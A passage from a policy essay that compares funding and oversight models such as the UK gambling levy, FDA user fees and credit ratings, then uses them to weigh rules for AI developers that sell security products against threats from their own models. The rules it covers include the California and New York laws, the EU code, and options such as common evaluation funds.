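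The UK government's *Gambling Levy Regulations 2025* replaced this system on April 6, 2025. Online operators pay 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings, betting shops and casinos pay 0.5%, and bingo halls and adult arcades pay 0.2%. An operator that fails to pay can lose its license, according to Public Gaming's *First statutory gambling levy invoices to be issued by UKGC this September*.

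The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, subject to final checks, according to a ministerial statement republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2025). Racing Post's *Government confirms plans to introduce new £100 million levy on gambling operators* gives the split as follows.

| Purpose | Share | Approximate sum | Who spends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 50% | £60 million | NHS England and public bodies in Scotland and Wales |
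| Prevention | 30% | £36 million | A public health office in England, and the Scottish and Welsh governments |
| Research | 20% | £24 million | UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder |

The industry pays for all of this but no longer picks the recipients. In February 2025, a minister told the House of Lords that statutory bodies should make the main funding decisions so that the money is spent appropriately.

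Some operators object to the cost. One bookmaker quoted in Racing Post's *Independent bookmakers face 'hammer blow' from new statutory levy on gambling operators* expected to pay nearly half a million pounds and called the levy "a huge tax which is not of our making". Independent bookmakers argue that most public concern is about online gambling and that betting shops should pay no more than arcades. The rates partly reflect this argument, since online operators pay more than twice as much as betting shops on the same revenue.

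The change has also disrupted the charities that relied on the old system. GambleAware, which had distributed most of the voluntary money, announced in July 2025 that it would close by the end of March 2026. In its *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* of the levy, the government promised to protect existing treatment services during the transition. It is too early to judge whether the new system treats more people or produces more critical research, and the evidence so far is mostly about how much money came in.

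The levy pays for repairing the harm gambling causes, but it does little to make gambling itself safer. An online operator that keeps £100 million from its customers pays £1.1 million. If it made its games less addictive and lost £10 million in revenue, its levy would fall by only £110,000. Two online operators with the same revenue pay the same amount even if one causes far more addiction.

### Drug companies and their regulator

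The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs, and those companies pay for much of its work. Congress introduced user fees in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 because slow reviews were keeping useful drugs from patients. In the 2025 fiscal year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million. Fees cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on its human drugs program.

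The fee that drug companies pay the FDA to review their applications looks like the issuer-pays model, but a company can't take its application to a more lenient regulator, and it owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The FDA therefore doesn't lose a customer when it rejects an application.

The industry's influence comes from the conditions attached to the fees. Congress has to renew the program every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry. One goal is to decide on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review. The law also restricts how the FDA can spend the fees. Until 2002, the fees sped up approvals, but the FDA could not use them to monitor the safety of drugs already on sale.

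Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. They also found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose slightly, from 3.1% in the eight years before the fees began to 3.5% in the eight years after. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe.

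Evidence about the deadlines is less favorable. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the data. If the finding is right, the likely cause is hurried work at the end of a review. A regulator funded entirely by taxpayers could make the same mistake under the same deadlines, though the FDA might not have accepted those deadlines without the industry's money.

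### Selection, payment and checking

The cases differ in which part of the relationship they change.

| Case | Who selects the reviewer | Who pays | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Random draw | Central pool, at a fixed rate | Engineers, who repeated 20% of readings |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Random draw | Fixed fee | Officials, who read the reports (as of 2019) |
| Italian towns | Random draw | Town, within national limits | National Court of Auditors |
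| US credit ratings | Issuer | Issuer | SEC, which supervises the agencies |
| British gambling levy | Public bodies | Operators, by law | Government |
| US drug review | Nobody; the law names the FDA | Applicants and taxpayers | Congress, and the FDA's own safety monitoring |

Who chooses the evaluator seems to matter more than who pays. Italy changed who chose the auditors but barely changed their pay, and still got better results. Drug companies fund the FDA but can't replace it, whereas a bond issuer can drop the rating agency it pays. These industries differ in too many other ways for a strict comparison, but the pattern makes sense, because a company that has to pay whatever the verdict can't use the payment to reward leniency.

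Random selection requires enough qualified reviewers. Italy had more than 150,000 registered accountants, and about 40 audit firms took part in the first year of the Gujarat trial. A few agencies dominate credit ratings, so a lottery among them would often pick the agency the issuer would have chosen anyway.

Neither random selection nor a fixed fee gives a reviewer a reason to work hard. An auditor with guaranteed work earns the same for a careful measurement as for an invented one, and saves money by inventing it. Re-checks deal with this when there is something to check against, as when an engineer measures the same chimney ten days later. But nobody can confirm a bond rating until the borrower has had years to default, and a drug's rare side effects may appear only after many thousands of people have taken it.

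Rules about who pays an auditor also leave enforcement to someone else. In Gujarat, the regulator seldom punished small violations, so a factory slightly over the pollution limit had little to fear from an honest auditor.

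## Which rules could work for AI developers

In Gujarat, an honest audit could lead to a factory's closure because a regulator had the power to act on it. Few regulators have such power over AI developers, but governments have begun to grant it. California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules on reporting AI incidents, and the EU's rules also call for outside evaluation. None of these rules restricts a developer that sells defenses against its own models, but they provide offices, deadlines and definitions that a rule about the conflict of interest could use.

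### What the law already requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act has the same thresholds and many of the same definitions (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The governor signed the final version on March 27, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

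In the EU, a code of practice for general-purpose AI models describes one way to comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing is optional, but the Commission has been able to enforce the Act itself since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

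| | California | New York (from 2027) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that count | Mostly deaths, injuries and catastrophes | The same | Also serious cyberattacks and serious harm to property or rights |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the financial regulator | EU AI Office |
| Outside evaluation | Developer states how far outsiders were involved | The same | Required, with exemptions |

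Both states also set a 24-hour deadline for telling the authorities when an incident puts lives at imminent risk.

The two state laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below those thresholds. It might have counted under a separate category, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if it also showed that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased. The EU code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that fits the attack much better.

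Deadlines do little about incidents that a developer fails to notice. California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so the law would not have made Anthropic find its earliest case sooner. New York's 72-hour period can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company there can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion.

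Customers will learn little from these reports, because California and New York exempt them from public records laws and will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. A hospital choosing a security scanner won't be able to look up whether the seller's own models have attacked anyone.

The EU code goes much further on outside evaluation. Developers must give qualified outside evaluators enough time, information and computing power, including access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, 20 business days is long enough for most risks. After release, developers must give other outside evaluators free access and normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. By contrast, OpenAI's agreement with Transluce prohibits publishing any results about models that only OpenAI uses.

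A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. Because the developer runs the search and picks the evaluator, it could set requirements that few candidates meet.

Both state laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban covers both exaggeration and false reassurance, so in principle it applies to a developer that exaggerates a danger to sell a defense. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it probably doesn't cover claims about how many software flaws a model found. The penalties are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which lawmakers cut from $10 million late in the process, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for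 later ones. A single security contract can be worth far more, according to SemiAnalysis.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to go further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and slower development overall. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that the audits would be independent and that the government could block training or releases. A developer would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to Parekh.

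David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day.

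Sacks has a point about cost. If audits and paperwork cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it, while Anthropic would spend about 0.03% of what it earned in the first nine months of 2026. A compulsory wait could also help whichever company is ahead when it begins. But a revenue threshold like California's would spare small companies, and outside evaluators could embarrass Anthropic as easily as its rivals. Amodei's principles also put duties on developers, not their customers, so they wouldn't directly create demand for Claude Security. If Anthropic proposed a law requiring every hospital to scan its code with an advanced AI model, that would deserve more suspicion than these principles do.

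Some critics share Sacks's distrust but draw the opposite conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and asks whether the industry should police itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, rejects President Trump's view that AI needs no regulation, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. If the worry is regulatory capture, it is better to have someone other than the AI companies write the rules than to have no rules.

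Congress may not act soon. In September, the industry's warnings met stubborn political resistance in Washington, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses from January.

### Six options and the failures they address

Amodei's plan would mainly stop developers from judging their own models. It would do less to stop a developer from exaggerating a threat to sell a defense, or from overcharging for it. The table compares six options that deal with the conflict of interest more directly.

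| Option | Overstated threats | Hidden incidents | Pricing | Self-judgment | Likely enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish revenue from defenses | Partly | No | Partly | No | Financial regulator |
| Internal walls | Partly | Partly | No | No | EU AI Office or an outside auditor |
| Outside confirmation before launch | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Government testing institute |
| Free baseline defenses | No | Partly | Yes | No | Consumer protection agency |
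| Common fund, assigned evaluators | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Public body that runs the fund |
| Full structural separation | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly | Competition authority |

Hidden incidents are the hardest to reach, because a developer would have a reason to hide them even if it sold no defenses.

### Publishing revenue and building internal walls

A rule could require developers to state, in every threat report, how much they earned from defenses in the past year and which related products they plan to launch soon. Complying would cost little. New York might be able to require this from 2027 without a new law, because the RAISE Act allows the state's new office to consider further publication requirements that promote safety and transparency.

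A developer could easily manipulate the figure it reports for revenue from defenses. If a bank pays $60,000 for scans and $500,000 for the Enterprise plan it needs to run them, the developer could report either $60,000 or $560,000. It could also leave out what it earns when CrowdStrike or another partner uses its models. Even with an accurate figure, readers wouldn't know how far to discount the developer's warning. The figure would be most useful over several years, because outsiders could then check whether the developer's warnings became more alarming as its security business grew.

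An internal wall would keep sales staff from editing warnings or choosing when to publish them, and the pay of the people who write warnings would not depend on security sales. US credit rating agencies already have to keep sales staff out of rating decisions. The EU code similarly bars the executive who monitors risk at a large developer from also running research, product development or other core business that could create the risk. But selling a scanner doesn't clearly create that kind of risk, so the head of security sales might be allowed to monitor risk as well.

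The wall should not block technical knowledge, since the engineers who build a defense need to know exactly how the attack works. It also can't cover a chief executive such as Sam Altman, who discussed both safeguards and Daybreak with the electric utilities. Employees on either side of it may own shares that rise in value with security sales.

Enforcement would depend heavily on employees who report violations. A California law protects staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities that their employer has broken the law. Such violations could include misleading the public about a catastrophic risk. The California law would give less protection to an analyst who reported a manager for exaggerating a smaller danger.

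### Confirming a danger before charging for protection

One possible rule would let a developer publish a warning about a danger immediately but not charge for a new defense against it until an outside tester had confirmed the danger. The AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview and Astra show that a government body can do this testing and tell buyers about the limits of its results.

Under the rule, a developer that expected an outsider to check its claim would have less reason to exaggerate it and more reason to prepare the evidence early. The tester could also check the defense by measuring how many attacks the product stopped.

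The rule's effect would depend heavily on what counts as a new product. Anthropic moved Claude Security from Opus 4.7 to Mythos 5 without launching a separate product, and a rule about launches might have missed the change. A developer could also warn about "AI-enabled attacks" in general, without making a testable claim about its own model. It could launch the product first and publish the warning a month later, or let a partner sell the product. The rule would therefore have to cover specific claims in sales material as well as official threat reports.

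### Requiring a free baseline

A free baseline would mainly address pricing. If it required developers to warn the organizations their models had attacked, it would also reveal some hidden incidents, at least to the victims.

The EU code lists "offering tools for other actors" among the ways a developer can reduce the risks of its own model, but doesn't specify a price. A developer can therefore present a paid scanner as a safety measure. The Commission could ask developers to offer a free version of any tool they rely on for this purpose.

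The easiest way to evade such a rule would be to supply a bad free version. A regulator could test for this by planting 100 common flaws in sample programs. If the paid scanner found 90 of them, the regulator might require the free one to find at least 72, or 80% as many. This would stop the developer from keeping all its good checks for paying customers. But it would also weaken the developer's reason to get better at finding common flaws, since part of the benefit would go to people who paid nothing, so the requirement should cover only those flaws.

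### A common fund and professional auditors

All large developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign evaluators and pay them from it. As in the Gujarat trial, random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks would leave developers little chance to reward leniency.

New York has created part of such a system. The RAISE Act requires large developers to pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The money supports the new office's work but doesn't pay for assigned evaluators, and the act doesn't specify how to calculate each company's share. Still, the fees give the office income that doesn't depend on the developers' goodwill.

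A rough calculation suggests that money is not the main obstacle. Suppose five developers each release six major models a year, and each model needs a separate evaluation for each of the four risks the EU code singles out: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. That makes 120 evaluations. If each takes five people 20 working days, the total is 12,000 days of work, or about 60 full-time employees. At $500,000 each, they would cost $30 million a year, or $6 million per developer, plus computing.

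Finding 60 people with the right skills and no close ties to developers would be harder, and a developer could hire away an evaluator who did well. Some lawmakers have tried to give the profession time to grow. An earlier draft of California's law required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but only from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law has no such requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final act also leaves out the audits in earlier drafts.

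The think tank interface argues that a requirement for outside assessment should come first, because it would give new evaluation companies the certainty they need to enter the market. It proposed making outside assessment the default in the EU, exempting developers only if a four-week search found no qualified evaluator. The EU code suggests a public call lasting equally long, 20 business days, but interface also wanted the AI Office to accredit and oversee evaluators. If the AI Office went further and assigned evaluators to developers, a developer could no longer end the search by rejecting every candidate.

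A report by the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, distinguishes confirmation, where outsiders check how a developer ran its tests, from robustness assessments, where they use their own methods. Confirmation is closer to what financial auditors do, so more firms could probably learn to do it. An auditor could pick 100 of a developer's claimed software flaws at random and check whether they were real and serious. But confirmation might miss a danger the developer never tested for, and a developer that controlled the scope could ask for confirmation alone.

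Evaluators may also need access to secrets, including the model itself, its training records and unpublished methods of attack. Each person with access makes a leak more likely. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises, and can confirm some claims by querying the model without seeing how it works. A developer could use security as an excuse to limit access, so the law would have to set a minimum level of access and let someone outside the company settle disputes.

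The public body would need its own experts to settle those disputes and repeat some of the tests. A government without such experts could still collect the levy and draw names, but it would have to trust the evaluators' results.

### Barring developers from selling defenses

Full structural separation would remove the revenue that gives a developer a reason to exaggerate threats. The developer would still have other motives, such as impressing investors with how powerful its models are.

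A developer banned from selling security products could still keep much of the revenue by selling model access to security companies for a share of what they charge. If the law banned that too, those companies would lose some of the best available models. The developer could also include its scanner in a coding tool and raise the tool's price. Or it might transfer its security business to a new company with the same shareholders, much as doctors in Taiwan set up pharmacies in other people's names. Competition authorities have experience with such arrangements, but their investigations can take years.

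The most serious drawback would be delay. Suppose 1,000 hospitals need to repair a weakness before attackers get a similar model in six months. With the developer's tool, 100 hospitals a month can finish the work, so 600 are safe in time. If an independent company needs three months to build an equally good tool, only 300 hospitals are safe in time. To reach 600, the company would have to help 200 hospitals a month, twice the developer's rate.

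Giving independent companies early access would shorten the delay, but with some risk of leaks. A narrower ban would do less damage. It would let developers keep selling defenses but bar them from supplying the only evidence that their products work, just as a certifier may not certify a product it makes.

### A warning and a product on the same day

Suppose a developer discovers that its new model can break into hospital networks. On March 1, it plans to announce the danger and launch a scanner that costs $100,000 a year. In its tests, the model broke into 60% of simulated networks, but nobody was defending them. Of the country's 1,000 hospitals, 800 have a security team on watch, which would reduce the model's success rate there to 15%. The developer hasn't tested the model against defended networks.

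Each hospital has a 10% chance of such an attack in a year, and a successful one costs $5 million. The scanner prevents half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

| | 200 hospitals without a security team | 800 hospitals with one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 60% | 15% |
| Expected loss per year | $300,000 | $75,000 |
| Value of the scanner per year | $150,000 | $37,500 |

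If every hospital relies on the 60% figure, all 1,000 buy the scanner, and the developer earns $100 million a year. The 800 with security teams each pay $62,500 more than the scanner is worth to them, or $50 million in total, even though nobody has lied to them.

California's law would not prevent this. The developer would have to summarize its risk assessments when it released the model and say how much outsiders were involved, but it could launch the scanner the same day. It would have no incident to report, because the model hasn't harmed anyone. Under the EU code, an outside evaluator might well have tested the model against defended networks, but the full report would go to the AI Office, and hospitals might see only a summary.

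Under a confirmation rule, the warning would still appear on March 1, but the developer would have to wait before selling the scanner. An outside tester would add defenders to the simulation and publish the 15% figure four weeks later. The 800 hospitals with security teams would then have good reason not to buy, and sales would fall to $20 million unless the developer cut its price.

The wait leaves all the hospitals without the scanner for four weeks, which raises their expected losses by about $4.6 million in total. That is much less than the $50 million a year they would have overpaid. But if attackers already had a similar model and attacks were ten times as likely, the wait would cost about $46 million, and the scanner would be worth buying for every hospital. The rule should therefore let the developer give the scanner away during the wait. The hospitals would lose no protection, and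 the developer would give up at most about $7.7 million in sales. The developer might refuse, so the government would also need the power to waive the wait in an emergency.

Requiring the developer to offer a free basic check for this one weakness would change what it can charge for its paid scanner. If the check prevents 20% of successful attacks on its own and all 1,000 hospitals can use it from March 1, it saves them $24 million a year in total. The paid scanner then prevents only a further 30%, which is worth $90,000 a year to a hospital without a security team and $22,500 to one with a team. No well-informed hospital would buy it at $100,000, so the developer would have to lower the price or build a better scanner.

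The developer could try to avoid both rules by warning that "AI models" in general threaten hospitals and adding the new check to a scanner it already sells. A regulator could object if the 60% figure appeared in the sales material, but would have much more trouble if a salesperson mentioned it only on the phone.
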